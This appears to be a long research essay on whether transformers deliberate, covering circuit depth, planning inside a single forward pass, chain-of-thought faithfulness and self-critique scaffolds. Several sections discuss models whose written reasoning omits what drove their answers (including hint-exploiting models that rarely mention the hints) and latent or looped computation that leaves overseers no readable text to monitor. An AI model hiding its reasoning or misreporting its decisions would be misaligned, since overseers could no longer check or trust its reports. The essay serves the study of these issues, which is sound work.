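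Adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰, a fact that *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) uses in its proofs. The additions can happen in parallel, so a longer list needs more gates but not more depth. Directed reachability, the problem of deciding whether any route leads from A to B on a map of one-way streets, is almost certainly outside TC⁰. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) points out that checking for a single street is a trivial lookup, within even AC⁰. Combining the lookups is the hard part, because a search spreads outwards from A and may need many rounds to reach B. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed right. Most theorists believe that NL extends beyond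 TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

A chain of thought gets round the limit because the model can write down where the search has reached and continue from there in the next pass. How much this helps depends on the length of the chain:

| Tokens the model may write, for an input of length *n* | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
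| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The third row assumes a simplified form of attention. All four rows describe what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not produce.

These results imply that no transformer of fixed depth can solve reachability on maps of every size, but one might still solve it on all maps with twenty streets. They also don't rule out comparing short plans in a single pass. Suppose a traveller must get from one city to another in exactly three flights, and there are 100 airports where she could change planes. That allows at most 10,000 routes, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once. The limit applies when the number of steps in the plan can grow with the problem. Sloman's deliberative systems can make plans of two steps or twenty,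 but beyond some plan length a single pass must lack the depth it needs.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how much depth real models have. They counted the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three steps: four additions at once, then two, then one. For the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they studied, with a billion parameters, the depth is at most

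4370 + 8 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only eight steps. The bound for the 27-billion-parameter version is 11,662. Most of these steps are parts of large sums, so thousands of them may amount to only a few dozen steps of anything we would recognise as reasoning. Still, that is a lot of machinery for a reflex.

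### Steps and plans inside a pass

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it uses its layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It uses 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, they drew a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the output. The diagram describes the substitute, so they tested it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model.

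In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which the model could have memorised. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step was therefore helping to produce the answer, although the word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the text.

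Another experiment tested whether the model improvises its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions in the line.

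The researchers also took 25 other poems and activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with the word they had chosen. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The line leads sensibly up to "green", so the planned word affects much more than the ending. This counts against Sun's comparison with someone who speaks without planning the wording. But the model used "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "delight". The experiment shows the model carrying out a plan but doesn't show it rejecting a bad one, though the artificial activation may have been too strong to override.

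Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half the poems. They also note that the substitute model takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one position to another.

Later work suggests that planning of this kind is not universal. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. A simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the models' internal vectors at the line break, and was more accurate for larger models. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors with those from a different run, and found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma relied on this information when it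 wrote the rhyme.

*What's the Plan?* (2026) reports a broader effect across many models, in which researchers could change a rhyme or the answer to a question by steering (adding a chosen vector to the network's internal state). The two findings may be compatible, because steering shows that a model will respond to a supplied signal, while patching is a better test of whether the model uses such a signal on its own.

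### What one pass leaves for the next

The process in the rhyme experiment spans more than one forward pass. The plan forms at the line break and shapes words that the model writes several passes later. This is possible because attention in those later passes can read the vectors saved from earlier positions.

There is a restriction on this reading, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe by calling stored work "depth-frozen". While processing position *t*, block *ℓ* can draw on an earlier position *t*′ only as it stood after some lower block *ℓ*′:

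*t*′ < *t* and *ℓ*′ < *ℓ*

Suppose block 40 of a 60-block model computes at the line break that the next line should end in "rabbit". In later passes, only blocks 41 to 60 can use this result. Only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the stack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries about 17 bits, whereas the vector at the top of the stack contains thousands of numbers.

A forward pass can build on intermediate results that earlier passes computed but did not write out, so it is not an isolated reflex. But these results can only feed into higher blocks, so a chain of unwritten steps ends after at most 60 blocks. The model then has to put the result into words or calculate it again. A hundred passes give the model far more room for parallel work than one pass, but they don't allow a longer chain of unwritten steps.

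### Answers without written working

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt gave models easy math problems to answer immediately, with no chain of thought. He expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. This puts different models on one scale, but the minutes measure human effort. A person may need several minutes for a problem because she does one calculation after another, while a network does many of them at once or recalls the results from training.

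Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the approximate sum, the other computes that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. A model may therefore be unable to report what it computes in a forward pass.

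Some models do better when they have extra tokens to process before answering, even meaningless ones. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted strings of spaces, full stops or dashes just before the final "Answer:" in a prompt. The models had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and no special training for this. The smallest gained as much as 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but larger ones gained much less. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy on these questions nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing.

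*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* explains that, in theory, such tokens add parallel width but no serial steps. A model might therefore use them to store more intermediate results, but not to follow a longer chain of reasoning. The models in this experiment may not have used them that way. The kind of filler mattered a good deal, which is odd if the models needed only space. Some strings may have made the prompt look more like text that tends to precede a correct answer.

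Language models are getting better at working without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can accomplish much more without a chain of thought than its predecessor, Sol. A change in the architecture may be one reason.

### Loops and hidden vectors

Everything so far assumes that a model goes through its blocks once for each token. A looped transformer runs some of its blocks several times before it produces a token. This technique is also known as recurrent depth. A 60-block model that runs all its blocks twice is as deep as a 120-block model, and a developer can add more loops without adding parameters.

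*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve directed reachability if it loops its layers a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. An example of the problem is working out whether one place can be reached from another along one-way streets. The usual method joins known routes end to end, which doubles the length covered each round, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 streets. A chain of thought of logarithmic length helps less with this problem, because it leaves the model inside TC⁰.

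Other designs pass a hidden vector from one token to the next. In Meta's COCONUT, the model's final vector becomes the next input directly, without a token being written. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues still writes a token each time, but combines it with the top vector from the previous pass. This lets an unwritten result return to the bottom of the stack and go through all the blocks again. Their models had a billion parameters and performed about as well as ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. They often wrote shorter reasoning, which is consistent with doing some of the work without words, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a similar design, which also made better use of training compute in models of 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters.

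A model that feeds its hidden vector back 1,000 times performs as many passes in sequence as an ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens, but the ordinary model has to go through a readable token at each step. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measure the longest stretch of computation that avoids such tokens. By their count, no open-weight model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and the maximum has grown slowly. When a model feeds back hidden vectors, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of hidden steps. A model the size of the smallest Gemma could then perform about 449,000 operations in a row over 100 such steps without producing any text for a human overseer to read.

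According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, OpenAI used looping in part of Astra. The company's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. It is unclear how much of Astra's improvement comes from looping.

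### Grading a forward pass

Sloman classed feed-forward networks as reactive, but by his definitions, whether a particular network is reactive depends on what it does. The Dallas example is still reactive, because Sloman allowed one reaction to trigger another within a reactive system, and the intermediate step, Texas, represents a fact about the world rather than a possibility under consideration.

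In the rhyme example, "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, which looks like Sloman's proto-deliberative case, where rival responses compete until one wins. Unlike Sloman's proto-deliberative systems, the model also represents a word it has not yet written and uses it to choose the words before it. But nobody has shown that the model compares the two candidates by what would follow from each. I would therefore call this planning proto-deliberative with a small deliberative element, and I know of no experiment that shows full deliberation in a single pass of an ordinary transformer.

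An experiment could test whether a model deliberates within a single forward pass. Suppose a model has to name the quicker of two train routes in one word. Going through Leeds takes 40 minutes and then 50, and going through York takes 60 and then 20. A deliberating network would represent both totals, 90 and 80, neither of which is in the prompt. Experimenters would change the features for York's total from 80 to 100 without changing those that represent York itself. If the model now answers "Leeds", its choice depends on comparing predicted outcomes. If it still answers "York", and only directly strengthening the "Leeds" response changes the answer, the choice is probably a competition between two responses. The result would have to hold for unfamiliar routes with different numbers of stages, since a model could have memorised a shortcut for common cases.

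Full deliberation in Sloman's sense also requires the system to describe how the options differ. Here, the network would have to represent York's ten-minute advantage and be able to use it for something else, such as deciding whether a ticket that costs £5 more is worth buying. The same test would work on a looped model, which has room for more and longer routes.

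## Does a chain of thought amount to deliberation?

A chain of thought lets a model make comparisons that may not fit into one forward pass. Whether writing them out counts as deliberation in Sloman's sense depends on how the text affects what the model does next.

### A trace that weighs two options

Suppose an agent has to get a parcel to Oslo by Friday, and today is Wednesday. The prompt lists two couriers with their prices, delivery times and collection times. The model writes:

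> Northway costs £30 and takes two days, so the parcel would arrive on Friday. But Northway doesn't collect until tomorrow, so it would arrive on Saturday. Swift costs £42 and takes one day. If Swift collects tomorrow, the parcel arrives on Friday. Swift costs £12 more, but Northway would miss the deadline, so I'll book Swift.

This trace represents alternatives. It describes two possible futures, each with several steps, and the model could have added a third courier or a route that used both. It also describes how the options differ, as Sloman requires. Nobody has shown that a single forward pass does this.

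Sloman's deliberator must also be able to consider sending the parcel with Northway without believing that it has gone. English marks the difference with words like "would" and "if", but a model could write those words and still be committed to whichever option it is writing about. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) provides some evidence on this from puzzles with several candidate answers. Han, Kim and Jeon used probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal vectors. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, a probe could predict that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. So the model seems able to bring up a candidate without having chosen it. A simple further test is to ask the agent later which courier has the parcel.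 If it sometimes answers "Northway", it has confused a possibility with a fact.

The remaining requirement is that the comparison determines the choice, and we can't establish this by reading the trace. "Book Swift" comes after the comparison, but the model might have booked Swift anyway, perhaps because the faster courier is usually the right answer in problems with deadlines.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

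One way to test this is to change the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of elementary science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

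The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population has at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, found no such option on the list, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended partly on the written numbers.

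Two further tests ruled out other explanations for why reasoning helped. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra forward passes alone were not enough. Rewording it made little difference, so the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could already answer without it. Relying on reasoning didn't always help much, since on a set of logic questions it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

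Later researchers used similar tests to find out which steps in a chain of thought matter most. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that the method had mostly been detecting where the answer was written. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

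Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%. This is evidence about how models read a finished solution, and they may behave differently when writing their own. When Garcia tested models as they wrote, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early. Lanham's test with inserted mistakes is less limited in this way, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including its conclusion.

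### Causes that the text leaves out

A comparison of options in a chain of thought may affect the model's choice and still omit something that affected it more. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

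Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. For example, Young told the models that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, or that it came from a stolen answer key. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 runs. Young used two methods to judge whether the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning. One relied on Claude Sonnet 4, and the other on keyword rules, with a panel of three models for unclear cases.

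| Model | Acknowledged hint, judged by keywords and panel | Acknowledged hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 18.1 |
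| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% | 23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | −2.6 |

The gap exceeds 30 points for Qwen3.5-27B, so these rates depend partly on the judge. Claude's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is nearly double the rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the tests. The rates also varied with the kind of hint. By Claude's judgement, models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

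*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also reason unfaithfully on standard benchmarks, where nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies it with different reasons each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

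These results show that a trace can be an incomplete account of a decision, but the trace may still have affected that decision. If the agent chose Swift partly because the prompt listed it first, the comparison in its trace might still have ruled out Northway. People also leave things out when they explain decisions they thought about.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

A more radical doubt comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training data included a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square *n* with the lowest value of

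*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. A* represents routes that nobody has taken, compares their estimated lengths and lets the comparison decide where to look next. If a model learned to search in this way, its trace would be a good candidate for deliberation.

The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with a search of a different maze. On one type of maze, a model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%. Training with the correct records raised this to 79.9%, and training with the shuffled ones raised it to 83.3%. On another type, the model trained with shuffled records solved 89.1%, and the model trained with correct ones solved 56.2%. The models trained with shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving.

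Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more meaningful. On the second type of maze, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling such text "thinking" is a dangerous metaphor because it misleads people about what models are and how to use them.

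The shuffled-maze result shows that reasoning text can improve answers without being deliberation, because a trace about another maze can't be a comparison of routes through this one. Other traces may still be deliberative, since these models learned to imitate records deliberately disconnected from the problem. Results were largely consistent for Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, but it too had been fine-tuned on the shuffled records. In Lanham's television example, by contrast, the model's answer followed the numbers it had written.

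### When the answer comes first

The opposite of deliberation is rationalisation, in which the model writes an argument for an answer it has already reached. Researchers try to tell the two apart by finding out when the model reached its answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B before they finish reasoning. The first is to stop the model partway and make it answer, the second is to use a probe on its internal vectors, and the third is to have another model guess the answer from the text so far. If the model needs its written reasoning, all three should become more accurate at about the same rate. If it is rationalising, the first two should be accurate early on, while the other model still can't tell the answer from the text.

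They found both patterns. On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, the answer was often available almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, it emerged gradually. The researchers also measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

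Two MMLU questions illustrate the contrast. On one about the term "New World Order", the probe on DeepSeek-R1 gave over 90% confidence to the final answer from the beginning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about how Python 3 differed, and both the text and the probe switched to a new answer.

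In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) also found early commitment in decisions about whether to use a tool. They could predict these decisions well from two models' internal vectors before the models had written any reasoning. Adding a vector that favoured or opposed using a tool reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available sets the volume. The unaltered model explains that it can't play music. With the added vector, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100.

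The researchers kept adding the vector while the model was reasoning, so although the result looks like rationalisation, it shows only that continuous steering can override the reasoning. It doesn't show that an initial leaning would have done so on its own. The prediction from before the reasoning matched the one at the end just over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

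*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, reports the opposite pattern. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe did little better than a text-only classifier at predicting the decision. At the end, the probe scored 0.976, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe can be misleading, however. In Han and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a probe could read the final answer easily one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but not sixteen tokens before, so it may have been detecting the next word rather than a decision. When they tested a reasoning model on MMLU, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, which fits Boppana's result for that benchmark. The model, task and probe all changed between the two experiments, so it's unclear which change made the difference.

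Settling on an answer early may also be sensible. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a confident model with limited computation gains little by rederiving its answer. If it makes a mistake partway through, it may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake.

Whether a chain of thought counts as deliberation depends on whether the reasoning could have changed the answer. Suppose someone expects to choose one courier, Swift, but first checks the collection times of another, Northway. She is deliberating if better times would have made her switch, and rationalising if she would have found a reason to choose Swift whatever the times were. A probe of a model before it reasons might give the same result in both cases, so researchers also need to change the information the model finds and see whether its answer changes.

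### The dispute over hard puzzles

Even if a written comparison can settle a choice, it may only work for small problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that reasoning models had a limit of this kind. The researchers, at Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

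2ⁿ − 1

moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that did not write long chains of thought. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better, with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their token limits. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

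A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), contends that the experiment mistook a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. (Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing.) The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At three tokens per move, the list would need over 98,000 tokens, and the limit was about 64,000. A model could instead show that it understood the puzzle by writing a short program that prints the moves. Some of the puzzles were also impossible. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so a score of zero there is not evidence about the model's ability.

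The reply is right about impossible puzzles and overlong answers, but these don't explain every failure. A ten-disk puzzle takes only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues observed models cutting their reasoning short well before reaching it. The reply suggests that models have some awareness of their own limits, so a model might not attempt a long list at all. Failing to finish for that reason wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had failed to understand the task.

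The reply's most useful point about deliberation is that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Once a player knows the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi, each move follows from a rule and there are no alternatives to compare. Writing out a thousand moves tests whether a model can apply a rule reliably, which a reactive system might do. The river puzzle has much shorter solutions but requires the player to consider crossings that lead to dead ends. A collapse on solvable versions of this puzzle would be better evidence of a limit on deliberation.

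These results show that a model can deliberate successfully about a small puzzle and fail on a larger one with the same rules. They don't establish a limit for reasoning models in general. The puzzle sizes at which these models failed are also out of date, because reasoning models have become far more capable since early 2025.

### Inner speech

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes that language models could serve as inner speech, the silent talking people do in their heads, within a larger system that also has perception, memory and ways to evaluate actions. He thinks that people who ask whether a language model can reason by itself are asking about the wrong system.

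He draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that young children talk to themselves while they work on difficult tasks. Jean Piaget considered this an immature form of conversation that children grow out of. Vygotsky thought it helped them direct their attention and remember what to do next, and that it gradually became silent. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying her shoes is using words to control her hands. Some experimental evidence suggests that language plays a similar role in adults. People who have to repeat distracting sentences get worse at combining the shape of a room with other clues to find their bearings.

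Several features suit a language model to this role. It produces one token at a time, so its output is slow and serial, like deliberate thought. Its sentences can combine familiar ideas in new ways, and other components can read them. One of Buckner's examples is a Google robot called Inner Monologue, in which separate modules describe the scene and report whether an action succeeded. Their reports go into the language model's prompt as text. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

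In another of his examples, Tree of Thoughts, a program has a model write and score several possible next steps, then continues with the best. With this method, GPT-4 solved 74% of the problems in a game where the player combines four numbers to make 24, compared with 7.3% on its own. Here we know that the comparison affects the choice, because the program's code selects steps by their scores. The scores may still come from a quick, reactive judgement.

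Buckner treats a chain of thought as a medium in which a system can deliberate. Whether it does depends on how the system's other parts use the words, which would explain why similar text can be essential in one system and make no difference in another. He also allows that text can help without meaning anything. In one experiment he describes, models trained to write dots before answering solved between 94% and 100% of problems that they couldn't solve without the dots. Lanham's model gained nothing from dots, but it hadn't been trained to use them.

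Buckner recognises that people differ widely in how much inner speech they report and some report almost none. In one study, people who reported less inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words but switched between tasks about as well as others. Words are therefore only one way to deliberate, so a model that doesn't write out a comparison may still have made one.

### Short and long chains

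Buckner treats inner speech as one component among several. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that a single process produces both fast and slow thought. They model people as having something like a language model in the brain and acting by completing patterns. In their theory, intuition is a short chain of completions and deliberation is a long one.

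In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind first is that the ball costs 10 cents. The same network that gives this answer finds that the ball costs 5 cents when it writes down the two equations in a longer chain of thought.

The theory also explains why people sometimes sense that their first answer is wrong. Two patterns compete, and the network gives substantial probability to each. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

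*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The entropy is about 0.29 bits if the two answers have probabilities of 95% and 5%, and 1 bit if they are equally likely. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people experience high entropy as conflict and have learned to respond by thinking for longer. Remembering a string of digits makes longer thinking harder because the digits keep interrupting the chain of thought.

Longer thought isn't always better. In one study, people interpreted figures about gun control that conflicted with their political views. Those who were good with numbers could be better at explaining the figures away. According to the theory, such a person's identity biases each step of the chain towards the answer she wants. The model that set the volume to 100 for "Baby Shark" did something similar.

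This account fits language models well in one respect, since the same forward passes produce an immediate answer and a long chain of thought. But length doesn't separate reactive from deliberative processes as Sloman defined them. A model can list a thousand Tower of Hanoi moves by rule without comparing anything, and it can compare two options in six words, as in "Northway would be late, so Swift." As Leibo and colleagues point out, repetition can also turn a deliberate sequence into a habit. The words may look the same before and after.

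### How sharp is the boundary?

Sloman's standard is fairly sharp, but whether a particular trace meets it is a matter of degree, because a comparison can make a choice more likely without guaranteeing it. In the parcel example, an experimenter could run the agent many times with the comparison altered to favour Northway, and many times with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing "dearer" to "more expensive". The comparison's influence would be roughly

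*D* = *P*(Northway | altered comparison) − *P*(Northway | harmless edit)

If the agent chose Northway in 70% of the first runs and 5% of the second, *D* would be 0.65. A value near zero would suggest rationalisation, but it could also arise if a good model noticed that the altered comparison was wrong and corrected it, since the prompt still contains the true collection times. The experimenter would have to examine those runs separately, because a model that catches the error is checking its reasoning rather than ignoring it.

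*D* should vary with the task and the model. It would probably be low when a capable model answers an easy recall question, judging by the experiments so far, and higher when the model needs the intermediate results, as in Lanham's algebra problems. It could also vary within a single trace. The agent repairing the hotel's booking program might deliberate about whether the function or the test is wrong, then a few lines later write out reasons for a repair it would have made from habit.

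## Can one model be planner, actor and critic at once?

If a model sometimes writes out reasons for a repair it would have made anyway, the repair needs a separate check. Developers often use the same model for the check. The scaffold calls the model once to propose a repair and again to look for faults in that repair. Both calls use the same weights, but they can have different instructions, different amounts of the earlier text, and different permissions. For example, the scaffold may apply the first call's edits to the program but ignore any from the second.

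One set of weights can fill several roles this way, one at a time. It is harder to show that the critic contributes anything the proposer didn't. Telling a model that it is a strict reviewer may change little besides its tone. Fan and Lan grade how deeply modern agents implement mechanisms from older cognitive architectures, and they give their lowest grade to a component that is only labeled "reflection". One of the higher grades requires a trigger that makes the component change what the system does next.

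### Four early designs

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model plan and act within a single growing text. They started with a set *A* of ordinary actions, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a drawer in a text game, and enlarged it to

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

where *L* contains anything the model can write in language. An action from *A* affects the environment and brings back an observation. A "thought" from *L* affects only the context, *c*, which grows by one entry:

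*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

In ReAct, the planner can influence the actor only through text that the actor reads later. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model completed 71% of games with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. On a simulated shopping site, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30% to 40%. ReAct did slightly worse than plain chain of thought on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It often failed there by repeating the same thoughts and actions, and it had no separate critic to detect the repetition.

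*ReAct* credits the gains to combining reasoning with action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. Its experiments suggest that ReAct worked because the examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, and that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the improvement. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance.

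Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, added a critic. Their scaffold has one model, *M*, and three prompts. The model writes a draft *y*₀, gives feedback on it, and then rewrites it with all the earlier drafts and feedback in view:

feedback: *f*ₜ = *M*(*p*_feedback, *x*, *y*ₜ)

revision: *y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*_refine, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

Here *x* is the task and each *p* is a prompt. The loop runs for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics, where GPT-4's score went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good.

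In other tasks, the content of the critic's feedback did matter. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to express the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with vague feedback and 0 with none. For making programs faster, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so most of the result didn't depend on the critic's feedback.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third role writes a note on what went wrong. The scaffold keeps the last one to three notes so that the agent can use them in its next attempt. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then went to another desk and failed. Afterwards it wrote that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went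 straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

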